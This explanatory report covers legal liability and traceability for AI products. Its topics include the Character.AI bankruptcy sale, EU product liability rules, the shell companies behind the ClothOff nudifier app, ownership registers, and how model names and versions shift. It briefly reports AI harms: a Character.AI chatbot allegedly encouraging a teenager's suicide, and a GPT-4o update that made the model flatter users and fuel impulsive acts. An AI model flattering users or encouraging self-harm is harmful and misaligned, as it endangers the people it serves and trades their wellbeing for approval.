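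Successor liability fits these deals badly. The developer still exists, so an injured person can still sue it, and a non-exclusive licence lets it keep the technology. But it may have lost the people who best understood the product, and if most of the money goes to shareholders, little may remain for later claims. Creditors can sometimes recover assets that an insolvent company transferred for too little in return. Federal bankruptcy law generally covers transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, and many state laws allow four years. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two years and two months after the Google deal, so a challenge would probably have to rely on the longer state-law period. Given the reported price, it might also have to focus on payments to shareholders.

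The licensee can be liable for its own part in the harm. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A Character.AI chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia also sued Google, the licensee, and did not need to show that it had inherited Character.AI's liability. In May 2025 the judge let her argue that Google had supplied a component of the app and aided Character.AI's conduct.

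The same ruling let Garcia's product-liability claims go ahead, without finally deciding whether the language model was a product under the law. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped represent her, overstated the result when it called the ruling "truly historic" and described the model as legally a product. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or appeal could decide the question.

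### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending lawsuits and regulatory investigations, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Only one of 28 potential buyers had made an offer, which was unusable, and the company's banker blamed the litigation and regulatory risk, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026).

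The company offered its assets in two parts. Disney bid $20 million for one part, a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims the company owned. Disney had already hired some of Character.AI's staff, so this was a second licence-and-hire deal, this time supervised by a court. The other part included the app, the models and their weights, the brand, nine patents, and users' accounts and chats.

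Disney also wanted legal protection. State attorneys general complained that the draft notice to creditors left out parts of the proposed sale order, including a ban on claims by litigants and government authorities and bars on successor liability. Character Technologies then rewrote the notice to list ten provisions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (2026). In one, Character Technologies gives up its own claims against Disney and the staff Disney hired, going back to "the beginning of time". This matters to injured users because any money from those claims would have gone to the estate that pays them. The users' own claims may be separate. In the GM litigation, Furman held that successor-liability claims do not belong to the estate if creditors lacked proper notice of the bankruptcy, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported.

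The states had less success with the sale rules. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule their objections, and he approved the bidding procedures on 4 November. The next day the company filed a standard contract for buyers. Rijo noted in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that it contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for any buyer of the platform and its users' data.

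On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the platform. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026) reports that, according to Delaware's records, the bidder was formed only the day before. The company told the court that its only connection to the bidder was the sale agreement, but did not disclose who owned the bidder.

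Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character Technologies had tried to keep the backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A public register of beneficial owners might have revealed the name without a judge's order. The backer's identity matters for liability because nobody can test for a de facto merger or a mere continuation without knowing whether the old owners have a stake in the buyer.

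Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) describes a sale contract, signed on 16 November, that depends on a court order. The order must shield the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before closing, allow the transfer of chats and account data without further consent, and impose no duties that the buyer has not accepted. Objections were due two days after the signing. Character.ai's promises to the buyer about consent, age checks and minors expire at closing, and the buyer does not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

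Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company has since announced that it will not transfer under-18 accounts or associated data to the buyer. This answers part of the privacy complaint, but those chats may be the best evidence of what a chatbot told a child, so someone other than the buyer will have to preserve them.

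Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. A backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration.

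The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), posted on 5 November, listed the court hearing for 3 and 4 December. The company's announcement after the auction replaced those dates with 7 and 8 December and said closing was expected around 31 December. As of early December, the court had approved neither sale and had issued no final order on successor liability. If the judge grants what the contract requires, a family harmed in 2025 could claim against what is left of Character Technologies, or against others who contributed to the harm, but not against the app's new owner.

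The GM ruling suggests limits to that protection. Smirks and Pangs would be liable for its own conduct once it ran the service. People harmed earlier could argue that they should have had direct notice of the sale, because the company has its users' account records and knows from years of litigation what kinds of harm they allege. The states had asked for a plain-language notice, sent to personal-injury claimants and posted on the platform. But the GM decision does not bind a court in Delaware, which is in a different federal circuit. The American Bankruptcy Institute also found it unclear whether the ruling applies to a pure third-party buyer, unlike New GM, which was essentially a continuation of the old business.

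### Who gains from a clean sale

The argument for selling a business free and clear of old claims is that a buyer who cannot measure those claims will bid less or won't bid at all. Suppose Marlow's business is worth $30 million to a buyer with no responsibility for the past. People harmed before the sale who have not yet come forward will claim $12 million on average, but could claim far more. A buyer exposed to those claims might subtract the $12 million and another $3 million for the uncertainty, and offer $15 million. If the sale freed the buyer from those claims, it would offer $30 million, which gives Marlow's existing creditors twice as much to share.

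But the unknown victims would otherwise have received $12 million of the extra $15 million from the buyer. Only the remaining $3 million is a real gain, which comes from removing the uncertainty. The argument is much stronger when the alternative is closure, because unknown victims then have no working business to claim against either, while customers lose the product and staff lose their jobs. Old GM employed about 240,000 people and was losing over $125 million a day. Character.AI's sale fits this argument to some extent. It first had one unusable offer and later received two bids above $22 million, though a fixed deadline and a public auction could also have attracted buyers.

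Buyers also argue that they shouldn't be liable for a seller's failure to give notice. In its petition to the Supreme Court, General Motors (2017) complained that the appeals court had exposed a "good-faith purchaser" to enormous liability for the seller's alleged failures of notice. *In GM, Second Circuit Takes a Wrong Turn* (Dandeneau, 2017) also criticised the court's treatment of unknown claims.

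People who don't yet know they have a claim cannot bargain over the terms of a sale, and future victims may have had no contact with the seller. *In re Grumman Olson Industries* (2012) involved a FedEx driver injured in 2008 in a truck whose maker had sold its business in bankruptcy in 2003. A New York federal court refused to let the sale order bar the driver's claim, because nobody could have given the driver notice at the time of the sale.

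Most future users of a hosted chatbot are better off than that driver, because the new owner will be running the service when any harm occurs. Downloaded weights are more like the old truck. If Marlow had published Wren's weights before its bankruptcy, copies would keep running on other people's computers, and a person harmed by one in 2030 might have no solvent company to sue. Other people fall between these two cases, such as children whose injuries come to light only years after the chats.

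Courts can protect future victims without blocking the sale. In asbestos bankruptcies, a court-appointed representative negotiates for these victims, and a trust holds money for them. An AI company's bankruptcy estate could likewise set aside part of the sale price, or buy insurance for late claims, and keep the logs needed to prove them. Existing creditors would receive less, so they have reason to resist these measures unless a judge or regulator requires them.

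### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, assigns liability according to the roles companies play in supplying a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Article 4 counts software as a product, and the recitals include cloud software and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

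A "manufacturer" is anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. In the pharmacy case, Fennick would be the manufacturer of DoseDesk. Marlow could also be liable if Fennick had integrated Wren as a component and Wren had made DoseDesk defective. If the pharmacy sold the assistant under its own brand, it would become a manufacturer too. Rebranding therefore adds a defendant, whereas under the AI Act it replaces one provider with another. All parties liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can recover the full amount from any of them.

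A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, also counts as a manufacturer. If product-safety rules set a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This defence is harder to use for a model that has been trained further than for a machine with separate parts, because the new training may change weights throughout the model.

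Claimants who cannot identify a product's manufacturer or another responsible party in the EU, such as an importer, can also ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. This gives resellers a strong reason to keep records of whose software they sell and where they got it.

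The directive has no rule on when the buyer of a business inherits its liabilities, so national law decides this. A company that buys Wren and sells it under its own name will be the manufacturer of what it supplies, but this alone does not make it liable for the March injury. If every liable party is insolvent or has ceased to exist, Article 8 allows member states to compensate the victim through a national scheme, but does not require them to create one.

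## Shell companies and registers of beneficial owners

Liability rules help an injured person only if she can find the company that harmed her and, when it has no money, the people who own it. Operators of some AI services try to prevent this by naming one company on the website, collecting money through others, and owning the service through yet another, registered in a place that keeps owners' names private. ClothOff, an app that turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, is a well-documented example.

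### Looking for the people behind ClothOff

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) concludes that ClothOff belonged to a loose network with three similar services, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes. The sites had near-identical layouts and payment pages, some Undress addresses sent visitors on to ClothOff, and one server hosted 35 web addresses for services of this kind. The reporters then looked up the companies named on the sites and in their payment accounts.

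| Company | Where its name appeared | What company records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech Ltd | Undress, Nudify and older copies of ClothOff pages | UK: formed in August 2023 at a London virtual office, with one owner |
| GG Technology Ltd | DrawNudes, a payment page and shops for video-game items | UK: formed in April 2022, with one owner |
| BS Europe OÜ | ClothOff's main site | Estonia: formed in 2016, with one owner |
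| Golden Falcon FZCO | Three payment pages | United Arab Emirates free zone: no owner that reporters could look up |
| Aurora Borealis LLC | A seller's account that took ClothOff payments | Delaware: formed through an agent who sets up companies for others |
| Sol Ecom Inc. | DrawNudes, which switched to this name during the investigation | Florida: one owner |

An open company register helped link two accounts that took payments for ClothOff. ClothOff's salespeople told buyers to pay by purchasing video-game keys from the accounts on G2A, an online marketplace. The accounts looked unrelated because one gave a Delaware address and the other a New Zealand one. But New Zealand publishes the names of shareholders, and its records showed that one man owned 96 of the 100 shares in the company behind the New Zealand account. He was also chief executive of Aurora Borealis, the company behind the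 Delaware account. He did not reply to Bellingcat's questions.

The company named at the foot of ClothOff's main site, BS Europe, was a less reliable clue. A year after publication, its owner told Bellingcat that the site was using the company's name without permission and that the company had never owned the site or taken its users' money. If that is true, the clearest clue on the site pointed to an uninvolved company. An ownership register could not have confirmed his account, because it records who owns BS Europe, not which websites the company runs. ClothOff also had an invented chief executive, whose portrait in an online interview appeared to be AI-generated.

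In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., which is not one of the six companies above. A classmate had allegedly used ClothOff on a beach photo of her. New Jersey 101.5 describes the company as the site's owner. It is based in the British Virgin Islands, which does not open its ownership records to the public. Her complaint also named two siblings from Minsk as the people who developed and run the service. An investigation by The Guardian, not a register, had brought them to light.

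Italy's data protection authority had contacted the same company by then, sending it a formal request for information on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) reports that on 1 October the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order did not close the business. ClothOff's main web address had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from the previous winter and spring, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception.

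### Where the court papers stall

A US lawsuit cannot get far until the plaintiff has formally delivered the papers to each defendant, a step called service. Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle in the New Jersey case. The company is probably easier to serve than the two people in Belarus, because companies in the British Virgin Islands must keep a registered office there.

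Courts can allow service by email or through a website, but not just because a defendant is hard to find. Kalish and Madara describe an unrelated patent case in the same New Jersey federal court in *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant*. The plaintiff had to show that no treaty prohibited the method, that it was likely to reach the defendant, and that an honest attempt at ordinary service had failed. The court refused the first request because the plaintiff had not provided enough facts. It agreed only after the plaintiff showed that a diligent search had failed to confirm the defendant's address in China. A family suing an anonymous app would have to pay for such a search before a judge considered any of its claims.

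San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 AI nudifier websites in August 2024 and later added more. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that his office had served eight defendants. Two had settled, and he expected to win by default against at least three that had not responded. His office was still trying to serve one more, eighteen months after filing the suit.

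Itai Tech was one of the three defendants expected to default. A free public register listed an owner's name and a London address for it, which helped with finding the company but not with getting anyone to answer for it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that a default judgment could still lead to orders affecting the companies that register web addresses, which might take sites offline. By February 2026, eleven of the sites had shut down, at least in California. Briver LLC, one of the two defendants that settled, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney (2025).

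Suing one company can also leave the rest of a group unaffected. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company Joy Timeline HK Limited over advertisements for a similar app, CrushAI. Within about a week, Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked other companies to it.

### How an ownership register works

An ordinary company register lists a company's directors and sometimes its shareholders, who may be other companies. A register of beneficial owners lists the people who ultimately own or control the company. The company must identify these people and file their details, usually a name, a date of birth, a country of residence and the kind of control they have. It must file again when someone's ownership or control rises above or falls below the reporting threshold, or when a listed detail changes.

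Most registers set the ownership threshold at about 25%. Suppose an investor owns 80% of Tarn Holdings, which owns 70% of Halden Group, which owns 60% of Marlow, the fictitious AI developer in the pharmacy case. Two companies stand between the investor and Marlow. Multiplying along the chain gives the investor's indirect stake:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336, or 33.6%

The investor's stake is over the threshold, so Marlow must name her. If she also held 5% of Marlow directly, her total stake would be 38.6%.

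Now suppose she owns 60% of Tarn, Tarn owns 60% of Halden and Halden owns 60% of Marlow. Her stake in Marlow is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 21.6%, which is below the threshold. But she still controls Marlow, because she can outvote everyone else at Tarn, Tarn can outvote everyone else at Halden, and Halden can outvote everyone else at Marlow.

For this reason, registers that multiply stakes along a chain of companies need a second test based on control. The UK avoids the problem by not multiplying. If a person has a majority stake at every link above the last one, UK law treats her as holding the last company's whole stake, here 60%. However, a UK company generally names the first company above it that has to keep its own ownership information public, so a reader may have to follow several entries to reach a person.

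Splitting a stake is a simpler way to avoid the threshold. The UK's ownership test covers only holdings above 25%, so four people with exactly 25% each all fall outside it. If the four have agreed to vote together, the law counts their shares jointly, but an outsider can't see a private agreement. A lower threshold would help only a little, because an owner who can recruit three stand-ins can probably recruit nine. Any threshold fails if one stand-in holds all the shares in name and follows the owner's instructions. Hiding the owner this way requires a false filing, so how well filings are checked matters more than the exact threshold.

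### Three registers, three policies

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | More than 25% | Generally more than 25%; 25% or more from July 2027 | 25% or more |
| Time to report a change | 14 days | Varies by country; 28 days from July 2027 | 30 days |
| Checks | Identity checks on owners and directors; banks report mismatches | National registers check filings; banks report mismatches | No routine identity check |
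| Who may look | Anyone | Authorities, banks doing customer checks, and people with a "legitimate interest"; some countries allow more | Authorities, and banks with the company's consent |
| Latest major change | Compulsory identity checks from November 2025 | National deadline for new access rules in July 2026 | Exemption of all US-formed companies in March 2025 |

The UK has let anyone search its register of "people with significant control" since 2016. For years Companies House, the agency that runs the register, had little power to question what companies filed. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners who were supposedly under two years old, and more than 10,000 companies that had listed an ineligible foreign company as their owner. These numbers are small for a register of about four million companies, but they include only errors that a computer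 could spot, which would not include a false name with a plausible birthday.

A related register of foreign companies that own UK property had larger gaps. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick reported in 2023 that the owners' details were missing or closed to the public for 71% of the properties it should have covered. Many of these cases were lawful because the company was held through a trust whose beneficiaries were not public.

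Since 18 November 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity through a government service or an authorised agent such as an accountant. People already on the register had to do so over the following twelve months. Itai Tech's founder registered it in 2023, before these checks existed. The check makes it much harder to register an invented person, but a paid stand-in with a genuine passport can still pass, because the check doesn't establish who owns the shares.

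A 2018 EU directive required every member state to open its register of beneficial owners to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in November 2022. One of the challengers, a company owner in Luxembourg, argued that publication exposed him and his family to risks such as kidnapping and extortion. The court held that giving the public access to a person's name, nationality, month of birth and holdings was a serious interference with privacy that was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. It accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime have a legitimate interest in the data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days.

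Under a 2024 directive that followed the ruling, journalists, academics and campaign groups can apply for access, and those who run the register normally have twelve working days to decide. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to write this into national law. Applicants must have a "legitimate interest" that concerns money laundering, the crimes whose proceeds are laundered, or terrorist financing. A patient harmed by a chatbot's bad advice does not obviously have one. The New Jersey plaintiff might have a stronger case, since selling sexual images of children is a crime that produces money to launder, but she would have to argue this before seeing any names.

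The United States passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 and began collecting reports on companies' owners in January 2024. The register was never public. The Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, expected about 32 million existing companies to file by the start of 2025, but a month before that deadline it had received roughly 10 million reports. Court orders then suspended and restored the reporting requirement several times. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99% of those originally covered. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they didn't have to name owners who are US persons.

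The rule therefore exempts Sol Ecom in Florida, Aurora Borealis in Delaware and the Delaware company that bid for Character.AI. Exempting companies by place of formation gives anyone who wants secrecy a reason to form a company in Delaware. The original duty did fall mostly on small businesses with nothing to hide, as supporters of the exemption point out, but a shell company is formally a small business too. New York's separate plan to make large AI developers disclose their owners covers far fewer companies.

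### A code that survives a change of name

Registers of owners are national, and the number each gives a company identifies it only in that country. The *Legal Entity Identifier*, or LEI, is a persistent 20-character code that identifies a company across borders. Regulators created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks struggled to work out how much the many companies in the Lehman Brothers group owed them. Anyone can look up an LEI's record for free.

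The record lists the company's legal name, addresses, legal form and national register number, along with its direct and ultimate parents. A parent here means a company that includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts, which is a narrower idea than beneficial ownership. In the example above, Marlow's record would show Halden as its direct parent and Tarn as its ultimate parent, but it would not show the investor, because she is a person. Companies can give a reason for not reporting a parent, for instance that no company consolidates their accounts.

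If Marlow became Plover Systems, its LEI record could keep "Marlow Compute" as a previous name. This would solve the hospital group's problem if incident databases stored the LEI. If another company absorbed Marlow in a merger, the LEI's issuer would retire Marlow's record and link it to the successor's LEI. Products lose their history most easily in asset sales, which normally leave no such link because the buyer and seller both keep their own LEIs.

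A company must renew its record every year, when the issuer rechecks the details. If it doesn't, the status changes to "lapsed". The code still identifies the same company and nobody else can take it, but the name, address and parent companies on record may be out of date. A lapse is not evidence that the company has closed. The foundation that oversees the system has regularly reported that a large minority of holders fail to renew on time. Many got a code only because financial rules required one before they could trade, and let it lapse once they stopped trading. AI developers generally have no duty to hold a code.

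### Trucking firms that come back under new names

A persistent identifier is also of little use if a company with a bad record can apply for a new one. US road-transport regulators have dealt with this problem for years. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives each interstate trucking or bus company a number and records the company's inspections, crashes and fines under it. Some owners close a company with a poor record and register a new one, which regulators call a "chameleon carrier".

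In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had carried on under a new identity. At the time, an applicant could reuse the old firm's name, address and phone number, because nobody compared applications with earlier records. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined likely cases of banned firms operating under new identities, some of them poorly hidden. One new bus firm was in a church, next door to the church's school, where the banned firm had its office. Another displayed the banned firm's brochures on its counter.

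FMCSA began vetting applications from bus companies and household movers, about 2% of all new applicants in 2010. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) tested a way to cover the other 98%, mostly freight firms, without investigating each one. Its method had two parts:

1. **Match.** The new applicant's details resemble those of a firm already on record.
2. **Motive.** The older firm had something to escape, such as a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating.

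FMCSA later adopted the same framework. Its report to Congress, *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers*, gives the formula for a match:

Score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × Social Security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × Dun & Bradstreet number + phone number + 0.5 × address

Dun & Bradstreet is a business-data firm that issues its own company codes. If each matching item counts as 1 before weighting and each other item as 0, a firm that keeps its phone number and address but changes its name scores 1.5. A shared company name adds to the score only if an officer's name also matches, so two unrelated firms called "Eagle Trucking" don't score for their name alone. Tax numbers count most because two firms rarely share one by accident.

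GAO applied its method to everyone who registered from 2005 to 2010.

| | With chameleon attributes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| Later in a crash that injured or killed someone | 996 (18%) | 18,838 (6%) |
| Later fined | 349 (6%) | 7,257 (2%) |
| Later ordered off the road | 415 (7%) | 33,760 (11%) |

Crashes involving the flagged firms killed 217 people and injured 3,561. The number of flagged applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010, but total applications also grew, so the flagged share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

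The threefold difference in crashes probably overstates how much more dangerous these firms are. GAO did not remove applicants that never operated, and so could not have crashed, and thousands of newcomers leave the industry soon after applying. Owners who re-register to keep an existing business going are presumably more likely to operate than other applicants, which would raise their crash rate even if their driving were no worse. The figures are still useful for their original purpose, which was to show an agency with few investigators where to look first.

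A match does not prove evasion either. People re-register after a divorce, a death or a move, and a firm may have bought another's trucks. If such innocent cases explained GAO's results, older firms with clean records would have matched new applicants as often as those with a motive for evasion did. GAO tested this and found that firms with a motive were about twice as likely to match. This supports using the method as a filter, but GAO said that only an investigation could show whether a given firm was a chameleon.

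The timing of the checks mattered as much as the matching. An applicant has to answer FMCSA's questions before it gets permission to operate, but once it has permission, the agency has to prove its case, under legal standards that in 2012 differed between states. The fine for evasion was then only $200 to $500 for a first violation. Between August 2008 and May 2011 the agency vetted 5,777 bus companies and movers and rejected 1,408 of them, for various reasons. Another 527 movers changed their applications to freight, which the agency didn't vet, and officials suspected that some did so to avoid scrutiny.

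The agency has since closed several of these gaps. According to GAO, it issued guidance for auditors in August 2012, began testing the match-and-motive method in June 2013, and extended vetting to all new applicants in February 2016. It began checking new applicants' identities in 2025. GAO has marked its recommendations as implemented, which confirms that procedures changed but doesn't show whether fewer chameleon carriers are on the road.

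Under another rule, from April 2012, FMCSA can order a firm to stop operating if it finds that the firm re-registered to avoid an order or hide its record. It can also merge the old and new firms' safety records, so that past crashes and violations count against the new name. The firm can contest the order before it takes effect. To decide whether the two firms are the same business, officials look at shared owners, managers, addresses, vehicles, phone numbers and customers, but no single factor is decisive.

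## When a model's name and its contents come apart

FMCSA can treat shared trucks as evidence that two firms are really one, because a truck's identification number stays with it whoever owns it. People who use an AI model over the internet see only a name, and the provider can replace the model behind that name or sell the same weights under another name.

### What one name can refer to

In the pharmacy case, "Wren" could mean any of four things.

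| Meaning of "Wren" | What it covers | Changes that matter after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | The exact numbers that training produced | Further training, merging or compression; copying or renaming the file changes nothing |
| A dated version | The provider's label for one release, such as "Wren, 11 February" | New weights or new default settings under the same date |
| A family | Every version sold as Wren | Any new release, which may cure old faults or add new ones |
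| A running service | A version together with its system prompt, filters, tools and settings | Any change to a part that could have affected the harmful answer |

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

Only someone who has the file can compute its hash. Everyone else has to rely on the dated label and trust the provider not to change which model it refers to.

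A small change can affect a model's answers more than a large one. Moving Wren to faster chips is a big engineering job but should leave its answers almost unchanged, while one extra line in the system prompt can alter thousands of them. After an incident, a change matters if it could have affected the behaviour that did the harm. Adding a calculator tool would hardly affect the blood-thinner answer, but removing a filter that checks for drug interactions could.

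### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and within a year had made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT without changing the name. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company reversed the update within days, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to different versions of the model in less than a week.

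| Dates in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user who chose GPT-4o got |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, depending on how far the rollout had reached |
| 25–27 April | The updated version |
| From late on 27 April | The updated version with a changed system prompt |
| 28–29 April | Either version, while OpenAI reversed the update |
| Afterwards | The earlier version |

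About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anyone harmed on 24 or 28 April could not tell from the date alone which version had answered. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since promised to announce subtle changes too. The episode is well documented because users noticed the flattery at once, but a change that affected only drug advice might have left no public record.

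The model a user picks may not be the one that answers. In September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional or sensitive messages, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. The switch may well have protected people, but it affected the conversations most likely to end up in an incident record.

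A single conversation can also include answers from two models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began opening old GPT-4o conversations in GPT-5, as Willison (2025) reported, citing the release notes. A transcript is therefore reliable evidence only if it labels each answer with the model version.

### New names for products and derived models

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. By then Bard had run on three families of models: LaMDA, PaLM 2 and, from December 2023, Gemini. A researcher who treats Bard and Gemini as two different models will miss the switch from LaMDA to PaLM 2 and date the switch to Gemini two months late.

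The rename also gave the chatbot and the model family the same name. Later that month the Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and Google said the feature ran on a separate model, Imagen 2. An editor who listed "Gemini" as the model behind the pictures would have been wrong, even though news stories used that name.

A new name can also hide where a model came from. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. Cursor did not mention this at launch. It confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

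Cursor later published its method. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the company trained Kimi's weights further on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model went into the base. Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi weights, followed in May. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) put Cursor's share of that model's computing at 85%.

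If both figures use the same accounting, Cursor nearly doubled its own training between the two releases while starting from the same weights. These percentages measure how much training Cursor did, not how much of Kimi's behaviour remained. If someone had found in February that Kimi K2.5 tends to write a particular security hole into login pages, Composer's customers would have had good reason to check for it, but in the first days after the launch they could not have known to do so.

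Cursor's users found the link because the company had left a trace. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker (2025) examined 760,460 models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, and noted that little is known about how such models are derived from one another.

### Resellers and abandoned names

A reseller can supply a different model from the one it names without the developer's knowledge. Software usually reaches a hosted model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. *Shadow APIs* are unofficial services that resell this access, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 shadow APIs, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The team then tested eight models at each of three popular services and compared their answers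 with those of the official versions.

In 11 of the 24 tests (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In four of these, they matched another company's model, and in seven, a different model from the same developer. For example, two services sold access to GPT-5 but returned answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In three more tests (12.5%), the answers matched the advertised model, but less closely than they should have.

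Few of these mismatches are likely to be false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues tested the matching method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, which would produce about one false alarm in 24 tests. But they chose the three services partly for their popularity, and they do not apply the rate to the other 14.

The right model can also perform badly under the wrong settings. At all three services, the answers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money. A patient harmed by one of these answers would probably blame Gemini, and an incident editor would then list Google as the developer. The reseller might be impossible to find. Fifteen of the 17 services had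 individual operators who did not clearly identify themselves, and four services had closed before the team wrote up its results.

A stranger can also take over an abandoned name on a model-sharing site. On Hugging Face, a model's address combines an account name with a model name. Suppose Marlow publishes a small version of Wren there, renames itself Plover Systems, moves the model to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face forwards requests from the old address to the new one. But Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the deleted account's name and put a different model at the old address. The forwarding would then stop, and software that still used the old address would load the stranger's model without warning.

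Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that relied on addresses open to this kind of takeover. After they reported the problem, Google began scanning its model catalogue every day for abandoned names. Software developers can protect themselves by requesting a specific revision, identified by a code for one exact state of the files. An incident record needs that code too, or people may blame Marlow for a file it didn't make.

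### When the version is gone before the investigation

A log records one output from a model. To learn how often the model produces that output, and why, an investigator has to run the same version again, usually many times. If Wren gives the dangerous answer in 5% of attempts, ten attempts have a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the investigator would need 59 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Without the weights, nobody can make those attempts, test whether the fault disappears under another system prompt, or compare Wren with a model suspected of being derived from it.

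Developers retire models much faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It had removed GPT-4o from the app a month earlier, when that model was at the centre of nearly a dozen lawsuits, Futurism reported. Some business customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. API access lasted longer, although OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest dated version on 23 October.

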